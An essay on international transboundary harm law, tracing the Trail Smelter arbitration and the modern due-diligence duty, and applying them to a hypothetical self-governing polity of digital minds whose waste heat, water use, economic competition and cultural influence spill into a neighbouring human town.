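# Transboundary harm law applied to spillovers between human and digital jurisdictions

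## Separate jurisdictions for humans and digital minds, and what would cross the border

The law of transboundary harm is the part of international law that covers damage activities in one country cause in another. It grew out of disputes between neighbours over smoke, rivers and dangerous industry. Accounts usually begin with the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which the United States sought compensation for damage from a Canadian smelter's fumes. The most prominent recent statement of the law is the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. All the disputes behind this law were between human societies.

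Some philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask how humans might live alongside digital minds. A digital mind is a computer-based mind, such as an advanced AI or an emulated human brain (a working copy of a brain in software), that may have interests of its own. A digital polity would be a self-governing society of digital minds, with its own territory or at least its own hardware. No such polity exists. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, stated that no government or international governmental body was known to have made a plan for the arrival of digital minds.

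Philosophers disagree about what would give a machine valid claims on others. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that it isn't obvious whether current or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) hold that even an AI that wasn't conscious could be a person in the political sense, with valid claims on the state, if it had a capacity for a sense of justice and for its own conception of a good life. They believe today's systems lack both capacities.

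### Why anyone would want a border

The case for separation starts from the problem that ordinary political rules work badly when minds can copy themselves. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers three widely accepted principles: welfare payments without discrimination, political equality and the freedom to have children. Given enough hardware, a digital population could multiply many times within one human lifetime. An equal basic income would then shrink below what a human can live on. If officials instead paid the money wherever it did the most good, it would go to the digital minds, because a sum that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Digital minds would also outnumber humans in elections. And if they keep multiplying until their wages only just cover their costs, wages fall towards the cost of running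 a machine, which may be too little to feed a person.

Limits on copying would help, and Shulman and Bostrom think some could be acceptable. For instance, anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. But Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

A border seems to solve that problem, though Shulman and Bostrom do not propose one. With two electorates and two welfare budgets, neither population could outvote or bankrupt the other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider a similar separation for a different reason. They doubt that a package of rights framed for mortal, embodied humans would suit an artificial person, which might split into duplicates, merge them again or restore itself from an earlier copy. They therefore ask whether the two groups would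 share one constitution or deal with each other under a "law of peoples", John Rawls's term for the principles that hold between separate societies. Other writers have speculated about two governments, with humans ruling Earth and digital minds ruling the rest of the reachable universe. This arrangement would include traffic across the border, since digital minds could still visit, work and trade in human territory, though they could not vote there.

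### What the proposals divide

Most of the proposals stop well short of a second government. The best-known figure in this literature comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who compare three policies for dividing resources: everything to humans; everything to "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can; or 99.99 per cent to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who cares only about total well-being loses almost nothing by accepting the 99.99 per cent policy. They suggest that an ordinary human might find it more than 90 per cent as desirable as humans getting everything, because digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now. An early bargain therefore looks attractive to both sides.

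In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman repeated the comparison in a list of propositions they put forward "very tentatively", and added some possible minimum shares. Everybody might get at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or living humanity might control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. For eight billion people the quadrillionths add up to 0.0008 per cent, less than a tenth of the 0.01 per cent share, while 10 per cent is a thousand times that share.

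None of the figures specifies how territory would be divided. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that existing territorial and property arrangements offer a stable framework, since nearly all future resources lie in outer space. They also want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. That would be hard to reconcile with a digital polity having sovereignty over its own machines.

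*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that humanity wall off Earth, or the Solar System, and keep it for humans forever. The post argues that people who fear for their own survival will reason badly about what the rest of the universe should contain, so it is better to guarantee their survival first. Humans would still decide what happens to the rest, and the post describes no government for whoever lives outside the wall.

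Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose nearly the same division of territory as a moral compromise. They would preserve Earth and some surrounding region for humans and other Earth life, and rebuild the rest of the accessible cosmos to hold as much moral value as possible. Neither side gives up much because Earth is a tiny part of the cosmos; even a preserve the size of the Milky Way might leave almost all of the accessible cosmos free for rebuilding. They call the case strong but not definitive. A strict maximiser of moral value has no reason to spare Earth, and someone who treasures the natural cosmos has no reason to give up the rest.

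At this scale, distance prevents much of the harm that might otherwise cross a boundary. A computer in another star system cannot warm a town on Earth or drain its river. One closer to Earth might do greater harm than either. Baum and Owe mention the possibility of rearranging planets into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of structures that captures a star's energy, and a swarm around the Sun could shade Earth.

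AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, puts the neighbours much closer together. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and centres on a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critical post, quotes its passage on land, in which the world is dividing by 2036 into three kinds of territory. Industrial zones hold gigantic mines and city-sized factories, run by robots with no people present. Arcologies are tall new complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. Everything else, 99 per cent of the world, becomes historic and nature preserves that look much as they did in 2025. The critic asks how this came about, who looks after the preserves, what happens to people who want to stay where they live, and who decides whose neighbourhood makes way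 for a warehouse.

None of these zones is a digital state. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up an interview with scenario co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, explain that each country would go on regulating its own AI companies while the others checked. If heat from a factory zone spoiled a neighboring farmer's harvest, the farmer would ordinarily go to a domestic court or regulator. If the zone were self-governing, the same damage would be a dispute between two jurisdictions.

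### The border example and its four spillovers

The border example is an invented case that puts numbers on that dispute. A digital polity occupies 100 square kilometres and draws 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. It lies 5 kilometres upwind of a human town. The two share a river that flows at 40 cubic metres a second.

A spillover is any effect of activity in one jurisdiction that people or digital minds feel in another. Heat is the simplest example. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the polity continuously gives off 10 gigawatts, an average of 100 watts per square metre of its land. The wind carries part of that heat towards the town. The effect is physical, so instruments can measure it, and it reaches the town whatever the townspeople choose to do.

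The polity's draw on resources can affect the town without anything crossing into it, because something the town was counting on fails to arrive. If the polity got rid of all its heat by evaporating water, it would consume about 4 cubic metres a second, a tenth of the river. Passing all the heat into the river instead would warm the water by some 60 degrees Celsius, which rules that out. Cooling with fans and dry radiators would spare the river but put the whole 10 gigawatts straight into the air, so the polity can ease one spillover by worsening another. The town and the polity also compete for shared stocks of power, land and metals. A shortage of any of these resources comes from their combined demand, so before anyone can call the polity's part of it a harm, someone has to say how much each side was entitled to take.

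Economic pressure works through prices. Suppose the polity sells accounting, design and legal drafting to the town's customers for little more than the cost of electricity. The customers are better off and the town's accountants lose their living, though nobody has trespassed or taken anything. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through market prices, such as a lower wage or a higher rent.

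*AI 2040* illustrates how large the effect could be. In its scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox report, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the state replaces the lost income with a citizens' dividend funded from its limits on computing. The dividend depends on the human government's authority over the AI companies. The town's government could not collect such a charge across a border unless the polity agreed. Separation would protect the human welfare budget from large numbers of digital claimants, but it would also deprive that budget of revenue from digital wealth.

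Culture spreads across the border as people in the town read the polity's news, listen to its music, make friends among its inhabitants, and after some years think differently about religion or politics. Kokotajlo expects something similar even without a border. In the interview he predicts that many ideologies will wither and that new ones will respond to new ideas, many of them discovered by AIs. Bostrom and Shulman sound more worried. They think important values and norms may be fragile in the face of AI-shaped culture and propaganda, and the safeguards they list include guardian AIs and special interfaces to stand between people and the most persuasive systems. It is hard to say when such influence is a harm, because the people whose minds change take part in the change and many may later be glad of it.

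These categories overlap a little. If the polity buys power from the grid that serves the town, it both uses up a scarce supply and raises the town's bills. The differences still matter a good deal to a lawyer, because the law of transboundary harm developed around fumes and rivers, and waste heat is much closer to a fume than a lost wage or a changed opinion is.

### The legal vocabulary

No court has ruled on a digital polity, and no published work seems to have applied transboundary harm law to one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce agreements, could help parties to bear the costs of their own pollution, but their suggestion concerns future agreements rather than existing law. Most conclusions about the border example are therefore new inferences from rules that human states made for one another, and they have less authority than the rules themselves.

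The rules on transboundary harm come mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Custom is a general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. It binds even states that have signed nothing, with a narrow exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. No treaty covers a digital polity, so the argument has to start with custom, especially the no-harm principle, which requires a state to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control. Harm is significant if it is more than detectable, but it need not be serious.

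The state of origin is the state from whose territory, jurisdiction or control the harmful activity comes. The affected state is the state where the harm occurs or may occur. In the border example, the polity would be the state of origin and the town's country the affected state, provided that a digital polity can count as a state. If the town instead dammed the river and left the polity's machines without cooling water, the polity would be the affected state.

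A legal duty can require a result or an effort. If a treaty forbade the polity from warming the town by more than one degree, that would be a duty of result, and the polity would be in breach at 1.1 degrees however hard it had tried. Under a duty of conduct, a state only has to do what others could reasonably expect of it. The no-harm principle is a duty of conduct, and lawyers call the standard due diligence. A polity that studied the local winds, installed good cooling equipment and warned the town in time could meet that standard even if the town grew hotter.

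When a state breaches an obligation, the law of state responsibility requires it to stop and to make reparation for the injury. Liability without a breach is a separate duty to pay for damage even though nobody broke a rule. Under strict liability, this duty applies even to a party that took every reasonable precaution. States have mostly accepted such duties by treaty, for particular dangerous activities such as launching objects into space. A careful digital polity might therefore overheat the town, satisfy the customary duty and owe nothing for the damage, unless the two sides had agreed on payment beforehand.

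## The Trail Smelter arbitration: what was decided and how it was proved

In the Trail Smelter case, Canada and the United States had an agreement about payment, a Convention they signed in Ottawa in April 1935. It created a three-member tribunal, which gave one award in 1938 and another in 1941. Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952) reproduces the Convention and both awards. Most of the text concerns crops, trees and weather, and the famous rule comes about sixty pages in.

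### The smelter and the valley

The smelter stood at Trail, British Columbia, in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles (11 kilometres) from the border. It processed zinc and lead ores and gave off sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures plants. The river valley runs between mountains into Stevens County, Washington. In 1925 and 1927 the owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, put up two stacks 409 feet high and greatly increased production. Sulphur emissions rose from 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930.

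J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid some farmers. These settlements stopped around the time residents formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose members could not settle without its board's written consent.

In 1928 the two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing US-Canadian body for boundary questions. The Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The Commission expected the company's new sulphuric acid plants to remove most of the problem. It recommended that the duty to cut emissions not extend to "occasional damage" from air pockets or freak weather, though the company would still have to pay for that damage. The United States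 rejected that definition, and in February 1933 it complained that the damage was continuing.

Under the 1935 Convention Canada paid the $350,000 for everything before 1932. The tribunal therefore never had to value the damage of 1930 and 1931, when, as neither side disputed, heavy fumes had killed trees. It had four questions to answer:

1. Had the smelter caused damage in Washington since 1 January 1932, and if so, what indemnity was due?
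2. If it had, should the smelter have to refrain from causing damage in future, and to what extent?
3. What measures or operating regime should the smelter adopt?
4. What compensation, if any, was due on account of the answers to the second and third questions?

The Convention required the tribunal to apply United States law and practice on similar questions as well as international law, and to consider both governments' wish for a solution "just to all parties concerned". The Canadian government had written in 1934 that it would be entirely satisfied with the principles American courts applied in such matters.

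### How the tribunal established the facts

The tribunal had an American arbitrator, a Canadian arbitrator and a Belgian chairman, and each government designated a scientist to assist them. In July 1937 the tribunal spent six days inspecting the smelter and the affected land, then held hearings in Spokane, Ottawa and Washington. The Convention gave investigators from either side the right to enter any property where the United States claimed damage.

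The expert witnesses agreed that the trees were in poor condition but disagreed on nearly every question of cause. American experts mainly blamed the gas, and Canadian experts blamed insects, disease, drought, bad logging and fire. An older smelter on the American side, at Northport, had also fumigated the area on and off until 1921. The tribunal thought the witnesses honest but quoted an American judge's remark that an expert who attributes every mark on a leaf to sulphur dioxide is no more convincing than one who always finds another cause.

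More useful evidence came from automatic recorders, which the two governments had run since 1931 to log the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air. In the growing season, the gas often reached points many miles apart at almost the same time. This contradicted the theory, shared by witnesses on both sides, that surface winds carried the gas down the valley, because it would then have reached the nearer recorders first. The tribunal replaced that theory with its own, in which the gas travelled in a stream high above the valley floor until the morning sun warmed the ground, mixing the air and bringing the gas down everywhere at once. Later measurements confirmed this pattern for summer. In winter the gas more often drifted along the valley, taking two to eight hours to reach Northport.

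Recorders could show that gas had reached a field but not that it had hurt the crop. To assess damage, the tribunal considered experiments in which scientists exposed plants to measured doses of the gas. It found these useful but too few, and some plants in the valley had apparently suffered at doses that never harmed plants in the test plots. Field surveys were also weak evidence because the two countries' experts had inspected crops at different times without comparing their findings.

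The worst gap in the evidence was that neither government had counted the trees standing on 1 January 1932, which the tribunal needed to know to value the timber lost after that date. A 1929 report had recommended that a forester, preferably from the American government, check the company's own survey by the summer of 1930, but the United States never had this done. The tribunal instead made an estimate from the surveys of G. J. Bayle, a Canadian witness, and adjusted it for fire, insects and growth. In the border example, a town that wants to prove what the polity's heat has done will similarly need years of temperature records from before the machines were switched on.

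The tribunal treated the existence of an injury, its cause and the money due as separate questions. It was demanding about proof of injury and cause but more relaxed about the amount. Following the US Supreme Court, it accepted that where a wrong by its nature prevents exact calculation, damages can rest on a "just and reasonable inference", even if the result is only approximate. The International Court of Justice relied on the same passage eighty years later, when it set compensation for environmental damage in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018).

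The tribunal's decision was due on 2 April 1938, but it warned the governments that meeting this deadline would force it to set a permanent operating regime for the smelter using data it considered "inadequate and unsatisfactory". The governments extended the deadline to the end of 1940, and later by a few more months. The 1938 award therefore settled compensation for damage up to October 1937 and ordered a trial period before the tribunal set a permanent regime.

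### What made up the $78,000

The United States claimed $2,100,011.17, including interest, under seven heads. The tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4 per cent of that.

The claim for cleared land was the strongest. The tribunal measured crop damage as American courts do in nuisance cases, by the fall in the land's rental value, which it took to be roughly the value of the lost harvest. It found reduced yields in every year from 1932 to 1936 and no proof of damage in 1937. It estimated how much land farmers would have sown without the fumes, added an amount for about forty farms close to the border because they were more exposed, and allowed for acidified soil in one small area. Owners of rusted metalwork got a nominal amount because nobody had offered evidence of the extent of the rust. The tribunal found no proof of damage to orchards.

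The claim for *uncleared land* was less successful. The tribunal saw no evidence that wild grasses were particularly sensitive to the gas and awarded a small sum for about 200 acres of pasture near the boundary. It based damages for merchantable timber on the value of the trees destroyed. It refused damages for seedlings that might have grown in 1932 from trees killed in 1931, calling that loss too speculative. It said that nobody could separate the fumes' effect on the forest's wider failure to regrow from that of fires and logging, but it still took the failure into account "to some extent".

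The tribunal awarded $16,000 for timberland and $62,000 for all the other land. It published no further breakdown, so readers can't reconstruct either figure.

The claim for livestock failed because the United States hadn't shown that fumes harmed animals or reduced their milk or wool. If cattle had less to eat, the payment for lost crops already covered that loss. The claim for property in the town of Northport failed because there was no proof of damage.

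The claim for damage to *business enterprises* failed on principle as well as on the evidence. It alleged that the fumes had impoverished farmers, who then spent less in local shops. The tribunal held that such damage, even if proved, was too indirect and remote to support an award. The International Joint Commission had already refused, for much the same reason, to compensate merchants for lost trade, professionals for lost clients and the county for lost taxes. In the border example, this would rule out a claim by a shopkeeper whose customers had lost their crops to the polity's heat. An accountant who loses clients to cheaper digital competitors has a different complaint, because that loss does not begin with a physical injury.

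The United States claimed damages for "violation of sovereignty", but the only loss it listed under that heading was the cost of investigating the fumes. The tribunal did not decide whether a violation of sovereignty could be compensated in itself. It disallowed the investigation costs, holding that the Convention's phrase "damage caused by the Trail Smelter" did not cover them and that two governments settling a long dispute should each bear their own.

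*Interest on the $350,000* failed because Canada had paid within the time that the Convention allowed.

In 1940 the United States again asked for its investigation costs, $89,655 for the years to mid-1936 and $38,657.79 for the years since. The tribunal refused to reopen the first sum, since an arbitral decision is final unless it contains a manifest error or new facts emerge. On the second, it distinguished money spent repairing an injury from money spent finding out whether there was one, and said that neither side had found any precedent for a government recovering the latter. This precedent is awkward for the border example, because whoever suspects a spillover may have to pay for years of measurement without ever recovering the money.

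The United States also claimed $34,807 for new damage since October 1937. The tribunal reviewed the recorded fumigations, considering their length, strength, season, time of day and the humidity, and concluded that the United States had not proved injury from any of them.

### The 1941 rule and its two conditions

After ruling on compensation, the tribunal considered whether the smelter must refrain from causing damage in future. It held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory or to people and property there. This rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. In American law, clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard than "more likely than not" but less strict than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

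Both conditions come from US Supreme Court cases between US states. When Missouri sued Illinois over sewage in their shared river system, the court required a case of "serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved", and refused an injunction partly because Missouri's own towns were also discharging sewage into it. New York lost a similar case against New Jersey when equally reliable experts disagreed about whether New York Bay would smell. The case most like Trail Smelter was Georgia's suit against two copper smelters in Tennessee. The court said that a state could insist on clean air rather than accept payment, but its eventual order required only a material reduction in the likelihood of damage.

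The Supreme Court required a high standard of proof because it was using an extraordinary power to control one state's conduct at the request of another, and the tribunal said the same was true of its own power. On that reasoning, the high standard applies only to orders to change behaviour, and the tribunal had not mentioned it when awarding money in 1938. But the 1941 wording has no such limit, and later readers have generally taken the whole sentence as one rule.

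The order to the smelter was stricter than the rule in one respect, because it did not require the damage to be of "serious consequence." As long as conditions in the valley stayed the same, the smelter could not cause any fume damage for which one private person could recover from another in an American court.

The tribunal also looked at a Swiss case, in which the canton of Solothurn tried to stop Aargau from using a shooting range near their boundary. The Swiss Federal Court first banned the shooting, then allowed it once Aargau had planned improvements. The court refused to require that Aargau eliminate all danger, and held that a range near a boundary needs no more precautions than one in the interior.

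### The operating regime

The trial period ran from 1938 to 1940, and Canada paid for it. The two scientists became the tribunal's technical consultants, with authority over the instruments on both sides of the border and over how the smelter ran. The company had to employ a meteorologist. The team sampled the air with balloons and aircraft and wrote a 374-page report. Meanwhile, the smelter had to meet provisional limits, such as 100 tons of sulphur a day during two fortnights when crops and trees were most sensitive.

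The permanent regime of 1941 limited the smelter's emissions according to the weather. Staff had to note wind speed and direction at least hourly. They also had to measure turbulence, using an instrument developed during the trial period, because strong turbulence disperses gas and still air lets it build up. Three recorders measured the gas, and the nearest, six miles below the smelter, sent its readings directly to the control office.

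Staff then looked up the maximum for that hour. *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, the United Nations printing of the awards, has the full tables, one for the growing season and one for the rest of the year. These are some of the growing-season limits, in tons of sulphur an hour:

| Time of day | Bad turbulence, unfavourable wind | Fair turbulence, unfavourable wind | Excellent turbulence, any wind |
|---|---|---|---|
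| Midnight to 3 a.m. | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 a.m. to three hours after sunrise | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Three hours after sunrise to three hours before sunset | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Last three hours before sunset | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Sunset to midnight | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The early-morning limits are the lowest because gas that collected overnight would come down when the sun rose, with little or no warning from the recorders.

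Some conditions required further cuts. If the nearest recorder showed 0.3 parts per million for forty minutes in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to reduce its emissions by four tons an hour, or stop altogether if turbulence was bad. Rain or snow required a cut of two tons. The smelter also had to go below the limits whenever prudent operation required it, and to send both governments a monthly summary.

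Seven weeks after the award, the consultants noticed a flaw in its drafting. Read literally, the zero limit in the table would often shut the whole plant, since small amounts of gas escape from parts of a smelter other than the roasting plants. The arbitrators confirmed that the limits covered only untreated gas from the roasting plants.

The United States had proposed a fixed payment whenever the recorders measured more than a certain concentration for a certain time, which would have spared it from having to prove damage. The tribunal rejected the proposal as an unnecessary burden on the smelter.

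The tribunal also provided for damage that the regime failed to prevent. If damage occurred after October 1940, an indemnity would be due even if the smelter had followed every instruction, but only once the two governments had arranged how to settle such claims. The United States could also recover up to $7,500 a year for monitoring if the governments agreed that damage had occurred that year, but this amount could not exceed the indemnity.

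From the end of 1942 either government could ask for changes. If the other refused, each would appoint a scientist, and the two would decide. If they disagreed, they would choose a third, and if they couldn't agree on a third, the president of the American Chemical Society would choose one. The scientists' decision was final. Investigators kept their right to inspect both the smelter and the land.

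### Its weight as a precedent

Wood (2007), in *Book Review*, discusses a collection of twenty-three chapters on the case. The contributors disagree sharply about the case's value. Several of the doubts start from the fact that the tribunal existed because both governments wanted it. The tribunal noted in 1938 that Canada had assumed international responsibility for the damage by treaty. Canada still argued that the fumes had done no harm after 1931, but it never claimed to be free to let them do harm. A digital polity that had signed no agreement could claim that freedom, or refuse to arbitrate.

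In its 1941 award, the tribunal held that Canada was responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". It based the general duty on legal scholars and earlier international decisions, and observed that Canada had not questioned the principle. The statement about responsibility outside the Convention seems to have been unnecessary, because the Convention already obliged Canada to comply, which would make the award better evidence of what lawyers in 1941 believed than of what a state must do without a treaty.

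The tribunal's reliance on American cases is also a weakness, though mainly for the two conditions, which came more from American law than the duty itself did. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air pollution, and it argued that disputes between US states were a reasonable guide where no contrary international rule existed. Later statements of the rule have changed the conditions more than the duty. Miller (2023), for example, applies the principle to the COVID-19 pandemic and requires "significant harm" rather than serious consequence.

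According to Wood, another critic, Ellis, argues that the award fits poorly with the international rules on state responsibility, and that most environmental treaties have ignored it in favour of prevention. Knox thinks the governments should have sent the dispute to a domestic court and let the farmers and the company argue it themselves. McCaffrey (2006), in *Of paradoxes, precedents, and progeny*, began by asking why national courts couldn't have resolved a quarrel between a private smelter and private landowners.

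Allum goes further and reads the case as a defeat for the farmers, who wanted the pollution stopped at its source. In his account, Canada acted more or less as the company's agent, while the United States gave the farmers only half-hearted support because its own mining industry feared a strict ruling. The decision let the smelter keep polluting as long as it timed its emissions and paid for serious damage.

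The awards partly support his view. The tribunal wrote that it sought a solution that would let the smelter keep operating, and noted that an American company might one day injure Canadian interests. Sulphur emissions fell from about 10,000 tons a month in 1930 to 3,875 in 1940, before the permanent regime began. The company's sulphur-recovery plants and, for a time, the Depression caused the drop. By 1940 the smelter was releasing a little over five tons an hour on average, and the new limits would mostly have affected when it released the gas. But on a bad morning the limit for the roasting plants was zero, so the regime did more than require payment for damage.

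Defenders of the award point to its influence on later law. McCaffrey calls it the "wellspring" of international environmental law and traces its influence through the Stockholm and Rio Declarations, two statements of principle from UN environmental conferences, to decisions of the International Court of Justice. Drumbl finds its influence in drafts on state responsibility and preventing transboundary harm by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. Murray, in *The Trail Smelter Case*, makes the more modest point that the tribunal had very little to work from but produced something others could use. Legal Planet's *International Court of Justice recognizes and values ecosystem services (sort of)* (2018) still credits the award with laying the groundwork.

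This is a good defence of the duty, whose authority no longer depends on one arbitration, but a weaker defence of the case as a model for other kinds of harm. The contributors who tried applying the case to refugees, internet wrongs and drug trafficking were generally sceptical, and Wood traces many of their reservations to the award's narrow idea of harm, its high threshold of proof and Canada's voluntary acceptance of liability. The same features would cause difficulties for anyone who brought an economic or cultural complaint against a digital polity before such a tribunal.

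In the 1930s the United States also alleged that slag, the solid waste from smelting, was entering the Columbia River, but it produced no evidence and the tribunal made no finding. The smelter kept operating after the settlement and continued dumping slag for decades, contaminating the riverbed on the American side. When the dispute resumed, the US Environmental Protection Agency pursued the smelter's Canadian owner directly under an American statute.

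## The duty to prevent significant harm to other states

A state can owe its neighbours a duty of care without having signed a treaty like the Ottawa Convention. The International Court of Justice usually says that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to another state's environment. This modern form of the no-harm principle covers far more than fumes, has a lower threshold than the "serious consequence" of 1941, and applies before any damage has happened. A state that has used all those means has met its duty even if the damage occurs.

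The Court brought most of the case law together in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Unlike a judgment, an advisory opinion isn't binding, but lawyers treat it as strong evidence of what customary international law requires.

### From a minefield to the climate

The Court first stated a general duty in a case about naval mines rather than pollution. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and sailors died. In 1949 the Court inferred from indirect evidence that Albania must have known about the mines, and held that it should have warned approaching ships. The Court said every state has an obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This obligation covers any kind of harm, but a state can rely on it only if it can identify a right of its own that the act violated.

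Diplomats set out the environmental version of this duty in two declarations. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration (1972) gives states a sovereign right to exploit their own resources, but also makes them responsible for ensuring that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas outside any state. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration (1992) repeats this almost word for word. Neither declaration is binding, but in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a general obligation of this kind had become part of international law. Taken literally, the two principles are severe, because they set no threshold of harm and offer no defence to a government that did its best.

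Both limits appear in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under Article 3, a state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders or, failing that, to minimise the risk. The commentary calls this an obligation of due diligence and gives the example of a 1986 accident at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz that polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating the industry to prevent the accident.

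Pemmaraju (2023), who led the last years of the International Law Commission's work on the articles, recounts their history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The work began in 1978 as a study of liability for lawful but dangerous activities, and stalled over questions such as what compensation a state should owe. In 1992 the Commission separated prevention from compensation and decided to finish prevention first. The UN General Assembly only took note of the resulting articles, so they are not a treaty. Their authority depends on how far states and courts accept them as a statement of customary law.

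The Court has largely accepted the main ideas. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court held that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It described prevention as a duty of due diligence. It also held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects, before industrial work that could do significant harm across a border.

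In 2015 the Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua and extended this requirement beyond industrial activities. Costa Rica had built a road beside Nicaragua's San Juan River without first assessing how it might affect the river. Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm, but Costa Rica had still broken the law by skipping the assessment. The only remedy the Court gave for this was a declaration of the breach. By the same reasoning, a digital polity that switched on 10 gigawatts of machines without studying the local winds could be in breach even if the town stayed cool, though the town might win only a declaration.

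Two advisory opinions then applied the duty to greenhouse gases. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which interprets the main treaty on the oceans, issued the first in May 2024 at the request of a group of small island states. It held that states need working laws and enforcement to prevent harm to the sea from emissions, and that the due diligence standard is stringent.

In the 2025 proceedings the Court rejected some participants' argument that the customary duty covers only direct damage by one state to another, and not climate change, which is global and to which everyone contributes. It pointed out that in 1996 it had already applied the duty to areas beyond any state's control. A risk of significant harm can arise from the combined acts of many states, even where nobody can work out each state's share. The duty can also cover an activity that is insignificant on its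 own. If the polity ran on natural gas, for instance, it would emit roughly 35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and it could not excuse itself by saying that this is a tiny part of the world total.

Subedi, in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* (2025), thinks the Court appears to have raised due diligence from a relatively soft principle to a powerful standard. That seems right for greenhouse gases but is less clear for a dispute between two neighbours. The Court called the standard stringent because the climate risk is urgent, threatens every state and is established by settled science. If the dispute were over ten gigawatts of warm air beside one town, the facts of that case would have to justify an equally stringent standard.

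### When the duty applies

The first condition is that the activity takes place under a state's *jurisdiction or control*. The International Law Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. A state can also have jurisdiction without territory, as it does over a ship that flies its flag on the high seas. "Control" covers cases where a state governs a territory unlawfully. South Africa had no right to administer Namibia, but the Court held in 1971 that it was still answerable for acts there that affected other states. The duty also covers private activity, so a government has to regulate a company that runs a dangerous plant.

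The harm must also be *foreseeable*. An activity carries a risk if a properly informed observer would have recognised one, even if the operator did not. The state of origin does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could have foreseen. However, it can't avoid responsibility by failing to investigate, because it has a continuing duty to identify dangerous activities. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, so that continuing to operate it now carries a risk.

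Harm counts as *significant* only if it has a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards, on something such as health, property, industry or farming. Neighbours have to tolerate anything less. A rise of a tenth of a degree in the town's temperature would be a detectable effect of the polity, and it would probably be significant if the extra heat killed crops or put more people in hospital. The Commission sets no numerical threshold. It concedes that "significant" is ambiguous and that applying the term is partly a value judgement, which can change over time. People might consider the loss of a wetland insignificant now and significant a decade later. The articles also cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, so they exclude economic and cultural spillovers that arise in other ways.

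The last condition is *risk*, which the Commission defines as the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. The definition covers a range from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disaster. It excludes a very low probability of harm that would be merely significant, such as a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling a single field. The duty would cover the polity's waste heat, which is certain to leave the machines and would probably do moderate damage. It would also cover a large cooling reservoir on a hill above the town, whose dam would probably never fail but could kill thousands if it did.

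In its climate opinion, the Court held that the standard of care required of a state rises with both the likelihood and the seriousness of the possible harm.

### What a careful government has to do

The Commission describes the required degree of care as that of "a good Government". Such a government has suitable laws and enforces them. It has an agency with the money and staff to inspect dangerous activities, and it withdraws permission from operators who break the conditions. Reasonable care also changes as technology improves, so a cooling system that was acceptable when the polity opened might not be twenty years later.

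A state can't wait for proof before acting. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2011 that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a potential risk, and the International Court of Justice agreed in 2025. This precautionary approach is part of due diligence, so it affects how much care a state must take under a duty it already has. The Rio Declaration's version is limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures.

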